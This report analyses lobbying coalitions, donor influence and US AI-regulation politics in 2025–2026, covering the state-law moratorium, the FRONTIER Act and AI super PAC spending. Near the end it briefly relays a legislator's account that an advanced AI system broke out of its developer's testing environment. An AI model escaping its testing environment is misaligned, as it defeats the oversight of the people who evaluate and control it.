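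The industry has the same opportunity. A company that can no longer persuade a legislator to vote against AI regulation can still ask for a higher threshold or a longer deadline. Public attention may therefore shift much of the contest between the two sides from the vote on a bill to its wording, where lawyers and technical experts could be more useful to a safety donor than additional advertising.

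## What happens to one donor's influence when many groups join the same side?

Issues that attract voters also attract organisations, so a safety donor may soon have many more allies. Their side may then win more often. At the same time, each extra dollar from the donor may add less to the side's chances of winning, and the donor may have less say over what the side asks for.

Researchers know most about whether larger sides win, because they can easily see whether a bill passed. They have a much harder time working out what one member of a coalition added or whose wishes shaped the bill's text.

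### How lobbyists crowd onto a few issues

Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, counted the groups active on a random sample of 137 issues, using about 19,000 lobbying reports from 1996. The median issue involved 15 groups, while the busiest, a huge spending bill, involved 1,788. The busiest 5% of issues accounted for more than 45% of the lobbying, and the least busy half for less than 3%. These counts include both sides of each issue, so they measure how crowded the issue was rather than how many allies a group had. Hug and Jourdain, in *Explaining Policy Bandwagons with Markov Models*, note that Darren Halpin found a similar pattern in 1,691 public consultations by the Scottish government.

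An issue's importance only partly explains how many groups lobby on it. Robert Bork and Anthony Kennedy were nominated for the same vacant Supreme Court seat, but 145 groups joined the fight over Bork and only 39 joined the fight over Kennedy. Baumgartner and Leech think that lobbyists copy one another. Few want to spend time on a cause that looks lost, but once a bill seems to be moving, both allies and opponents join because others have. If so, early money could occasionally set off a much larger effort, though nobody can reliably predict when. A donor who gives after the rush has begun adds to an effort that would have grown anyway.

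A group may struggle to make a noticeable difference on an issue that involves hundreds of others, while a group working alone may get a few useful lines into a bill. Baumgartner and Leech counted groups but did not measure their influence, so this is an argument rather than a finding. They did find that nonprofits seldom work alone. On the 32 issues with only one or two organisations, just one of the 41 participants was a nonprofit or citizen group. One union lobbyist told them that half the union's lobbying staff had spent over a year on a single trade bill. Safety groups could likewise put all their staff on a famous AI bill and have nobody left to follow an obscure rule that matters more to their donors.

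### Does the richer side win?

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for about four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and sorted the participants into 214 "sides". A side was everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together.

Resources were a poor guide to who won, both for individual organisations and for whole sides. No measure of an organisation's resources, including lobbying budgets and campaign contributions, had a correlation with success as high as 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The side with more combined resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. Sides did better when they had allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs.

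Part of the explanation is that opponents respond. The side that opposed permanent normal trade relations with China had the House Democrats' whole vote-gathering operation, but lost to a side that included the White House, many businesses and the Republican leadership. Another reason is that rich and poor groups often want the same thing. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so a wealthy company's record of success looks much like that of its allies with little money.

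These results make it unlikely that a side can count on winning just by outspending the other, but they do not show that extra money is useless. Groups decide how much to spend partly based on how hard they expect the fight to be, much as incumbents raise more when they are in trouble. Spending could therefore help a side even if the richer side wins only about half the time.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), they recorded where 30 leading interest groups and ten industries stood on more than 2,000 policy questions, and found that these positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did. The two results may be compatible, because Gilens and Page looked at which established groups were on each side. Such groups may have built up members,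 contacts and a reputation over decades, which a donor who arrives with a large sum for one campaign does not have.

*Informational Lobbying*, a review of the wider research, assigns 60% confidence to the claim that the side lobbying more is slightly more likely to win. It also rates the evidence as considerably worse than in other areas of social science. That seems about right, since good researchers still disagree about the basic result.

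### Different allies and more allies

The kinds of groups on a side may matter more than their number. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) studied 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, using records of which organisations publicly supported or opposed each one. Most bills die because a committee never takes them up. Lorenz tested which kinds of support were associated with a committee amending a bill or sending it to the full chamber.

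The main measure was "interest diversity", the number of different industries and causes among a bill's supporters minus the number among its opponents. Three oil companies count as one, while an oil company, a union and a church group count as three. When diversity rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the probability of committee action rose by 9.3%. The same change in the number of supporting organisations minus opposing ones was associated with a 10.8% fall. Contributions from the political action committees of the industries and causes involved had no clear link with committee action.

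The fall is surprising, but it does not prove that extra allies do harm, because groups may come together to support bills that are already in difficulty. The fall does suggest that a tenth AI safety organisation adds little to a letter that nine others have signed, whereas a nurses' union or a farmers' association might add a good deal.

In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explains this by the shortage of committee time. Chairs prefer bills that can get through the later stages, and backing from many kinds of groups is an early sign that legislators from many kinds of districts will support a bill. That sign is more valuable when different parties control Congress and the White House, because a bill then has to please more people. Lorenz found that diverse coalitions had more influence in such periods, while large but uniform ones did not.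 Chow reported that the November elections gave Democrats control of Congress, so with a Republican president, divided government will begin in January 2027.

Diversity can also make a coalition less successful. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions did better than uniform ones on issues that were prominent among lobbyists, but worse on less prominent issues. Junk argues that policymakers care more about breadth of support when many groups are watching, and that members with little in common cooperate better under pressure. On less prominent issues, a diverse coalition still has to hold its members together, but policymakers give it little credit for its breadth.

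Federal agencies seem to behave differently. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that groups co-signed on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of varied organisations, and larger and better-funded coalitions also had more influence. Coalitions did best when few people were paying attention, which is the reverse of Junk's result. Agency officials are not elected, so they may value a varied coalition more for its information than for its political support.

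Agreement seems to help as well. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced federal rulemaking when their members agreed and some could supply technical information. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the president's budget office and found that lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rules. Haeder and Yackee expected groups to have the most influence when the groups agreed with one another. But agreement will be harder to reach as a coalition adds different kinds of members. All these studies compare coalitions that formed on their own, so part of each result may reflect the issues that such coalitions choose.

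### Who pays for a cause that everyone shares?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If a law benefits everyone in a group, members gain whether or not they helped pay for the campaign for it, so each has a reason to let others pay.

Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to each of 100 companies, and spending $1 million on lobbying raises the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. A company that pays for this alone gains $500,000 on average (5% of $10 million), which is $500,000 less than it spent. The 100 companies together gain $50 million on average. Each would like the campaign to happen, but none has a financial reason to fund it alone.

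Olson expected such campaigns to depend on members with an unusually large stake, or on organisations that exist for another purpose and lobby as a sideline. Two of Baumgartner and colleagues' cases fit this. Telephone companies paid the whole cost of a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone services, while dozens of citizen groups lent their names. In a campaign for federal spending on AIDS drugs, each drug company gave $5,000 and each activist group $500. The citizen groups in the tax campaign still contributed something the companies could not have supplied alone, because their support made the campaign look like more than corporate self-interest.

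Olson's argument applies less directly to a donor who cares about everyone's safety. Such a donor counts the full $50 million in the example and would pay $1 million for it. But other donors may think the same way. If all of them care only about the total given, a new gift lets the others give less, and the campaign ends up with little more money than before.

There is hardly any direct evidence on how often political gifts displace one another. The closest evidence comes from research on charities that receive government grants. In a 2017 review, Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that an extra dollar of government support reduced private gifts by an average of 64 cents in experiments. In studies of real donations, it was associated with an increase of about 6 cents. The experiments isolate cause and effect better, but their participants see exactly what others have given, which real donors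 often don't.

A large early political gift may also attract other donors rather than replace them, if lobbyists join campaigns that seem to be moving, as Baumgartner and Leech believe. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its bipartisan support as a sign that it will succeed. A gift is more likely to displace other money late in a campaign with a fixed budget, when it mostly saves another donor from filling the gap. If that donor spends the money on another safety project instead, the gift has in effect paid for that project.

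### Who decides what the coalition asks for?

Most research on coalitions cannot show what happens to one donor's influence, because of how researchers define success. Baumgartner and colleagues grouped everyone with the same goal into one side and recorded the same result for all of them. Lorenz checked whether a committee acted on a bill. Neither method shows whether one member got a clause it wanted into the text while another lost one.

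The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies of every size in many industries, offers some indirect evidence. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the political scientist Mark Smith found that the Chamber could take a strong position only on questions that united business, because on other questions it would have alienated many of its members. A broad AI coalition would face the same limit. A union worried about lay-offs and a donor worried about engineered viruses could both support "strong AI safeguards", but the more members a coalition has, the vaguer its common demands are likely to be.

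The tax campaign suggests that a donor's timing can matter as much as its money. The telephone companies chose the goal and then looked for citizen groups that agreed with it. A campaign's founder can set the goal and recruit people who support it, but a later donor who wants a different goal has to persuade existing members to change theirs.

### A $2 million gift in a small coalition and a large one

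An invented example shows how far the three effects can diverge. A donor gives $2 million to a campaign for a federal AI law, and especially wants the law to include a clause requiring tests for help with biological weapons. In one case the campaign has $4 million in total, and in the other it has $40 million. Suppose that the law's chance of passing is

*P* = *x* / (*x* + 40)

where *x* is the campaign's total spending in millions of dollars. Each extra million adds less than the one before, and the law has an even chance once spending reaches $40 million. The formula ignores opponents, and given the findings on the 98 issues it is probably generous to money.

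To measure the donor's say over the campaign's demands, suppose that funders get one vote per dollar and a demand needs more than half the votes. In the small campaign, four groups give $500,000 each. Together they can only tie with the donor, who needs the support of only one group to pass a demand. The Shapley–Shubik index, a common measure of voting power, is based on funders agreeing to a proposal one at a time in random order. A funder's power is the share of orders in which its votes bring the total above half. The donor's votes do this unless the donor comes first, so the donor's share is 80%. In the large campaign, 19 other funders give $2 million each, so all 20 have equal power.

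| | $4 million campaign | $40 million campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's share of the money | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that the law passes | 9.1% | 50% |
| Chance without the donor's $2 million | 4.8% | 48.7% |
| Percentage points that the donor adds | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Donor's voting power | 80% | 5% |

The law is more than five times as likely to pass in the large campaign, but the donor's gift adds less than a third as much to its chances, and the donor's voting power falls to a sixteenth of what it was. If other funders would replace half of the gift, the donor adds only about 0.6 points to the law's chances.

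Voting power also depends on how the other money is divided. If a single newcomer gave $21 million of the $40 million, that newcomer could decide every vote alone, and the donor's voting power would be zero. Real coalitions rarely vote by the dollar, but a donor can have similar influence by threatening to leave. The small campaign would lose almost half its chance of success without the donor, so its members have good reason to make concessions. Members of the large campaign have little reason to do so, because the donor's departure would barely change its chance of success.

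### When the large coalition is worth more

A donor might reasonably prefer a small say in a campaign that may win to control of one that will probably fail. But suppose the testing clause gets into the law with a probability equal to the donor's voting power. The chance of a law with the clause is then 7.3% in the small campaign and 2.5% in the large one, so a donor who cares only about getting such a law should prefer the small campaign.

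That assumes the clause depends entirely on the donor's power over the other members, which often isn't true. A group that wants lower electricity bills has no reason to oppose tests for biological weapons, and may accept the clause as a favour. If the clause has more than about a 15% chance of surviving in the large campaign, the donor is more likely to get it there.

The donor may also value a law without the clause. If such a law is worth at least about a tenth as much as one with the clause, the large campaign is better for the donor, despite the donor's tiny share of the votes. But a law without the clause could also do harm, for example by overriding stronger state laws. If that harm were a tenth as large as the benefit of a law with the clause, the small campaign would still be better for the donor than no law, but the large one would on balance be worse.

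A donor can also benefit greatly from a coalition without having much reason to fund it. Suppose the donor values a law without the testing clause half as much as one with it. The large campaign is then worth more than three times as much to the donor as the small one, but the donor's own $2 million achieves only about a third as much in the large campaign. The donor might do better to spend the $2 million on something the other 19 funders neglect, such as experts who can draft the clause and explain it to committee staff. Useful experts can get a coalition to listen to them even if they bring no money, as the citizen groups in the tax campaign did with their good reputation.

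A donor probably loses the least influence in a broad coalition when the coalition only wants to stop something. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending an existing policy was one of the best predictors of success, better than having money. Groups that oppose preemption only need to agree that Congress should not pass a particular bill. They can have different reasons for wanting to keep state AI laws, so a safety donor gives up little by working with people who mainly care about data centres or jobs. If the same groups try to write a federal law together, they have to agree on its text, and their demands compete for space in the bill and for legislators' time.

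## What has sharing the cause with other groups meant for AI safety donors?

In 2025, AI safety groups helped stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. A year later, two members of Congress proposed a federal safety law that would override some of those state laws, and the groups had to decide whether to accept the trade.

### Who wants AI regulated, and for what?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, was the most prominent safety group in the second campaign. Its president, Brad Carson, co-founded Public First. Most of ARI's partners are better known for other causes. MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan* lists the groups that joined ARI in a 2026 petition to protect state laws: Demand Progress, Design It For Us, Encode, Public Citizen and a Massachusetts chapter of Indivisible. Encode is the only one of these that works mainly on AI.

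| Who wants regulation | What they mainly want |
|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports for the most advanced models |
| Child-safety groups | Limits on chatbots and social media that harm children |
| Unions | Protection for workers whose jobs AI changes or replaces |
| Artists | Control over the use of their work to train models |
| Civil rights and consumer groups | Protection from discrimination, deepfakes and loss of privacy |
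| Data-centre opponents | Lower power bills and local control over construction |
| Left-wing populists, such as Senator Bernie Sanders | Curbs on corporate power, including a pause in AI development |
| Right-wing populists, such as Senator Josh Hawley | Curbs on large technology companies |

These demands rarely contradict one another, but the groups differ in what they can give up. If Congress passed strong rules for the most advanced models and cancelled state AI laws in return, a safety group might gain more than it lost. A child-safety group could lose chatbot laws it had fought for and gain nothing. Data-centre opponents would have less to lose, since a ban on state rules for AI models would probably not affect zoning.

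Safety groups accept such allies partly because they doubt they can win without them. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that the cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with constituencies that have power of their own. McCoy also expects Congress to act on AI one way or another, and thinks whichever constituencies organise will shape the law.

### The 2025 moratorium

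In May 2025 a House committee approved a clause in a large budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Five days later a group of civil rights and consumer organisations opposed it in a letter to Congress, published by the National Consumer Law Center as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). ARI also campaigned against the clause, alongside Common Sense Media, a group that works on children and technology. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* quotes Carson's warning that the clause could remove transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists, each of which appealed to a different ally.

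Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to get a version of the clause through the Senate (Alvarez, 2025). On 1 July Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved an amendment to remove it, and the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. The clause was unpopular in both parties, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

The fight was closer than the 99–1 vote suggests. The House had passed the moratorium, and only days before the Senate vote Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a shorter version, which she then abandoned. Even Cruz voted to remove the clause. No donor's money can have decided a vote that lopsided, but pressure on a few senators might have mattered while Blackburn was deciding.

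*Seductive Salience*, by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an alliance against the moratorium that ran from artists in Nashville to people who warn of AI catastrophe on *War Room*, a right-wing talk show. Leicht thinks it was enough that they all disliked Cruz or the moratorium. Blackburn later published her own federal framework, which MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes as covering consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. These topics reflect many of the allies' concerns.

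The victory also had to be defended. By November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering putting a similar measure into the annual defence bill, Alvarez reports. The White House then tried other methods, including direct pressure on Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, and an executive order telling agencies to challenge state laws. Donors who want to protect state laws may therefore have to pay for several campaigns, although each new one should cost less to organise if the alliance stays together.

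### What survived in the state laws

With no moratorium, states passed laws about severe risks. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that these laws require large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a document about each new model's capabilities and limits. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model. Illinois also requires outside audits.

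The safety provisions survived, but in a mild form. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 only after vetoing a more aggressive bill, SB 1047, as Tran (2026) notes, and New York's governor had the RAISE Act softened. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who supports safety regulation, says Elon Musk's xAI meets California's requirement with a bare-bones document that describes its practices in general terms. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

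The pressure to weaken these bills came mainly from the two governors and the industry. There is little sign that child-safety groups or unions displaced the safety provisions with their own. But state laws are an easy test of whether such provisions can survive in a broad coalition. California alone enacted 24 AI laws in 2024 and 2025, by Tran's count, so each group could seek its own bill. Congress passes far fewer laws, and a group often has to get its clause into a large bill that many others also want to change.

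### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft of such a bill, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan had favoured more oversight of AI. Trahan wrote that she acted because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April.

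The draft would have turned the main state requirements into federal ones and made them easier to enforce. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo regular audits by licensed outside organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, would have received up to $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. Bullock considers the rule-writing power especially valuable. CAISI could use it to set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and bar auditors with conflicts of interest, two matters the state laws mostly leave open.

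In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Public First and Anthropic had said they might accept roughly this kind of trade. The dispute was over whether the draft's safeguards were strong enough to justify this loss of state power.

ARI began advertising against the plan in Trahan's district on the Monday before the draft came out, when she had announced only that she was working on a bill. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* puts the cost at six figures. One advertisement cut from 1960s civil rights marches to a claim that "AI oligarchs" wanted to reverse civil rights and had Trahan on their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over grim headlines about AI. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose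 Preemption* that more than forty civil society groups had already written to Trahan and that the petition had over 4,000 signatures.

The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, also published a survey that Monday. Its *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) found that a wide majority of voters in the district opposed weakening chatbot laws and protections against catastrophic AI risk. Because an advocacy group published the poll and it asked about "weakening" laws, it provides little evidence of how voters would weigh new federal rules against old state ones. ARI also worked with two state senators, one from each party, on a letter of opposition that 203 state legislators signed, according to Michael Moore's office's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*.

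Safety groups opposed the draft, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry and labour groups did too. Neither sponsor seemed to have the support of their party's leaders.

### Did the alliance cost safety groups a good deal?

Leicht thinks safety groups gave up a lot to gain allies. When an issue becomes prominent, he argues in *Seductive Salience*, politicians attach it to what they already care about, such as unemployment, children or the power of large companies. Their support for AI regulation then rises and falls with the public mood on those subjects. Public attention can stop a bill or pass a sweeping one, but it is poorly suited to policies that do harm if they are slightly wrong. Leicht includes rules for the most advanced models among these policies, because clumsy rules could lead companies to keep their best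 systems for internal use, where the public has less influence over them.

Leicht applies this to the draft in *The Flood*. He argues that the alliance that defeated the moratorium was well suited to delay, but most of its members would never trade state laws for narrow safety rules. Safety groups therefore rejected real gains in safety, and ARI's advertisements hardly mentioned the draft's safety provisions. Leicht admits he liked the draft and doubts it would have passed anyway. He thinks the greater harm is that other politicians will hesitate to propose a compromise if they might face advertisements against them.

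Carson argued that the draft gave up too much. MacKenzie quotes him in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* as saying that it would turn today's "floor" for state laws into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states had acted on technology while Congress stalled, and that the draft would leave them unable to respond to new harms as the technology changed quickly. Leicht says the groups also believe that public concern and new state laws will keep improving the terms Congress offers. If so, an early deal would lock in a weak law.

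Bullock's legal analysis supports much of Carson's case, even though Bullock covers only catastrophic risks and praises the federal rules. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to decide what it means. Bullock expects them to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. The Supreme Court did so when it held that California's ban on selling certain meat was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let California regulate. Similarly, a chatbot law that companies could satisfy only by retraining their models might count as regulating development.

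The draft could therefore have cancelled some child-safety laws and parts of Texas's and Colorado's AI laws. It would also have blocked stricter safety laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, and Bullock thinks this matters more. He concluded that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good if enacted unchanged.

Allies' demands cannot fully explain why safety groups opposed the draft, because someone who judged it mainly by its effect on catastrophic risk also thought Congress should not pass it. Leicht's criticism applies better to the advertisements. They did not tell viewers that the draft contained safety rules, so they could not build support for a version with better terms. But the public cares more about children and discrimination than about extinction, so an advertisement about audit rules might have persuaded nobody.

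### What happened to the draft

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's rules for advanced models. It left out the workforce and education sections. The safety provisions were the part that moved forward, even though critics of broad coalitions often worry that allies' demands will push safety out of a bill.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
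| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | A narrower set, aimed at laws on catastrophic risk |
| Length of the override | Three years | No end date |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a breach of federal law | No channel for reporting breaches of the act |
| Federal office in charge | CAISI, with up to $100 million a year | A new under secretary of commerce, with funding still unclear |

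The narrower override and the faster deadline are clear gains for safety groups. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports the new deadline and welcomes a public register of the largest developers and yearly checks on whether auditors remain independent. Other terms became worse. The override is now permanent, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office will be unprepared and have too little power. It also notes that the official in charge could raise but not lower the computing threshold at which the rules apply.

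Several people who had criticised the bill thought the seven-week wait had improved it overall. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise published by Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had backed the petition against Trahan's plan, called the new version a step in the right direction. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, endorsed the bill. Trahan's office chose favourable quotations, and none came from a union or a major children's group.

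Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was more critical but did not reject the bill outright. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the revisions but objected that the override would begin at once, while the new audit system would take years to set up. He also questioned whether AI companies should decide for themselves if a dangerous model's benefits justify its release. Most of these objections concern safety. If ARI's alliance had committed it to opposing preemption on any terms, it would probably have rejected the bill, so it seems to have kept more freedom to bargain than Leicht feared.

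It is harder to say what caused the improvements. Trahan's office credits seven weeks of comments from outside groups. The advertisements and the legislators' letter may have persuaded the sponsors to narrow the override, but legal critics were asking for the same change. The 72-hour deadline seems more likely to have come from people who had read the draft closely, since the advertisements did not mention it. Two events also helped. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, which made the lack of a proper law obvious. In the week the bill appeared, according to Representative Erin Houchin, an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment (Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

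The list of sponsors is a rough check on Leicht's worry about frightening politicians away. Mollenkamp reported in June that four other representatives had joined Trahan and Obernolte in releasing the draft. All four also sponsored the bill, so the campaign did not scare off anyone who had already taken a public position. But in early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed only those six sponsors. Other members may have stayed away because of the advertisements, or because few bills attract sponsors over the summer of an election year.

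The bill was then still in committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that by mid-September none of the 11 other AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They will need a Republican president's signature and, as Leicht notes, 60 votes in the Senate. To get these, they will probably still have to accept some limit on state laws, so safety groups can expect to face the same choice again, with allies who have less to gain from a deal.

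## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

AI-focused super PACs spent about $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. White (2026) calculated this total in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, using FEC filings up to 3 November. The super PACs spent about $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, by promoting candidates or attacking their opponents. Late reports and corrections could still change the total, but probably not by much, because super PACs must report most purchases within a day in the last weeks of a campaign.

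Most of the money went to primaries, and a single House primary in New York took more than a quarter of it.

| Spending | Amount | Groups included | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All House and Senate races, to 3 November | $79 million | All AI super PACs | White |
| Primaries | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Sledge |
| New York's 12th District primary alone | $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Sledge |
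| General election, to late October | $8.5 million | Leading the Future and Public First | The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) |
| Contested general-election races, to late October | 5% of direct spending | AI super PACs | Sledge |

The two networks together spent about $59 million on the primaries and general election. Much of the other $20 million presumably came from smaller groups, including the conservative Alliance for a Better Future and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation.

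By late June, safety-minded groups had spent nearly $28 million and industry-minded groups $22 million, according to a Transformer count cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In the general election, the industry side spent more. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. That would leave only about $1 million of the two networks' combined $8.5 million for Public First.

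The best breakdown by type of seat combines AI money with cryptocurrency money. White found that 72% of the $249.5 million from both industries' super PACs went to competitive contests, 18% to safe ones and 10% to likely winners. However, 105 of the 171 contests were safe.

### Why published totals differ

Trackers differ in which groups they include. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) followed 17 committees that had raised more than $237 million by 12 June. Two months later, White's tracker put fundraising by AI-focused committees at $107 million, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Austin Jenkins, 2026). The two spending figures were much closer, at over $54 million and $55.5 million. White's figure covers only federal races, but AI groups also spent on state ones.

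Transfers between committees can also inflate a total. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $40 million to its own Democratic and Republican super PACs. Adding up what each committee received counts that $40 million twice. Counting only what committees spend for or against candidates avoids the problem but leaves out lobbying and advertisements about policy.

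Published counts of AI money vary, even for a single race. For example, counts of the AI money supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Differences of this size don't affect any conclusion below.

### Why high win rates prove little

A group can have a high win rate without influencing any election. If it backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, it should expect 19 wins even if its money has no effect. Fairshake, the crypto network whose methods Leading the Future copied, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

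The primaries show the same pattern. White's *Election results* gives an election-night count of 88 seats where crypto or AI super PACs had spent money on primaries. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80, but 28% of their dollars had gone to the losing side, so they lost disproportionately in expensive races. In March the two industries spent nearly $20 million, much of it from crypto, on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

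Leading the Future's choices in Republican primaries show why it is hard to tell whether its money affected the results. After a series of wins, it promised $1.5 million for candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News noted that all three districts were reliably Republican and that Donald Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates. All three candidates had primary challengers, so the money might have mattered, but a Trump endorsement is a strong advantage in a Republican primary even without a super PAC's help.

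A group's wins would be more informative if compared with the number that forecasters expected before it spent anything. If a group won 12 races when forecasters expected 9, that would be some evidence of influence, though the group might also just be good at spotting underrated candidates. White found that the large crypto and AI networks did not back a single underdog, so their wins could provide little evidence of this kind.

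### The New York primary

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the primary effectively chose its next member of Congress. Alex Bores was one of several Democrats running to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target because of his work on the RAISE Act. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from leading the race at the time.

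Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent between $12 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the source, and other super PACs that want strict AI rules brought the pro-Bores total to $18 million or $19 million. No AI company spent heavily to help the winner, Micah Lasher, but Rogelberg reports that Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, contributed $10 million.

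Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second in a field of five. But Lasher was hardly an ally of the industry. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The two sides disagreed about what the result meant. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Carson called it a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because safety donors had shown how much they could raise. He also thought pressure from Public First's super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the industry's network had entered the race as a "genuinely frightening force" but no longer looked imposing by the end. Adam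 Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed these accounts as spin, which he said is needed only "when you don't succeed."

Leading the Future had defeated its main target, Bores, but it did not mention him in its election-night statement and instead expressed support for "strong and smart guardrails". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought the group arguably should have backed Bores, since Lasher might prove worse for the industry.

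The contest also shows why safety donors should consider what a win would change. Bores knew more about AI safety than most candidates and would probably have given it more time in Congress. But donors spent at least $18 million on a choice between two supporters of the same law. As public concern pushes candidates towards similar positions on AI, helping one beat another achieves less, even if advertising wins as many votes as before.

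Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, also ran for Congress in 2026, in San Francisco. Rogelberg wrote in late June, after California's primary, that New York was still the only place where both sides of the AI dispute had spent against each other in the same race. Wiener's record made him as natural a target as Bores, so writing prominent AI legislation was not enough to draw competing spending.

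### What was another million worth?

A simple model shows how the value of money falls when both sides spend heavily. The economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why there was so little money in politics, later helped to popularise this way of describing contests:

*p* = *x* / (*x* + *y*)

Here *p* is a candidate's chance of winning, *x* is the money spent for the candidate and *y* is the money spent against, both in millions of dollars. If the two sides spend equal amounts, the chance is 50%. The marginal value of money is the rate at which *p* rises as *x* rises:

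marginal value = *y* / (*x* + *y*)²

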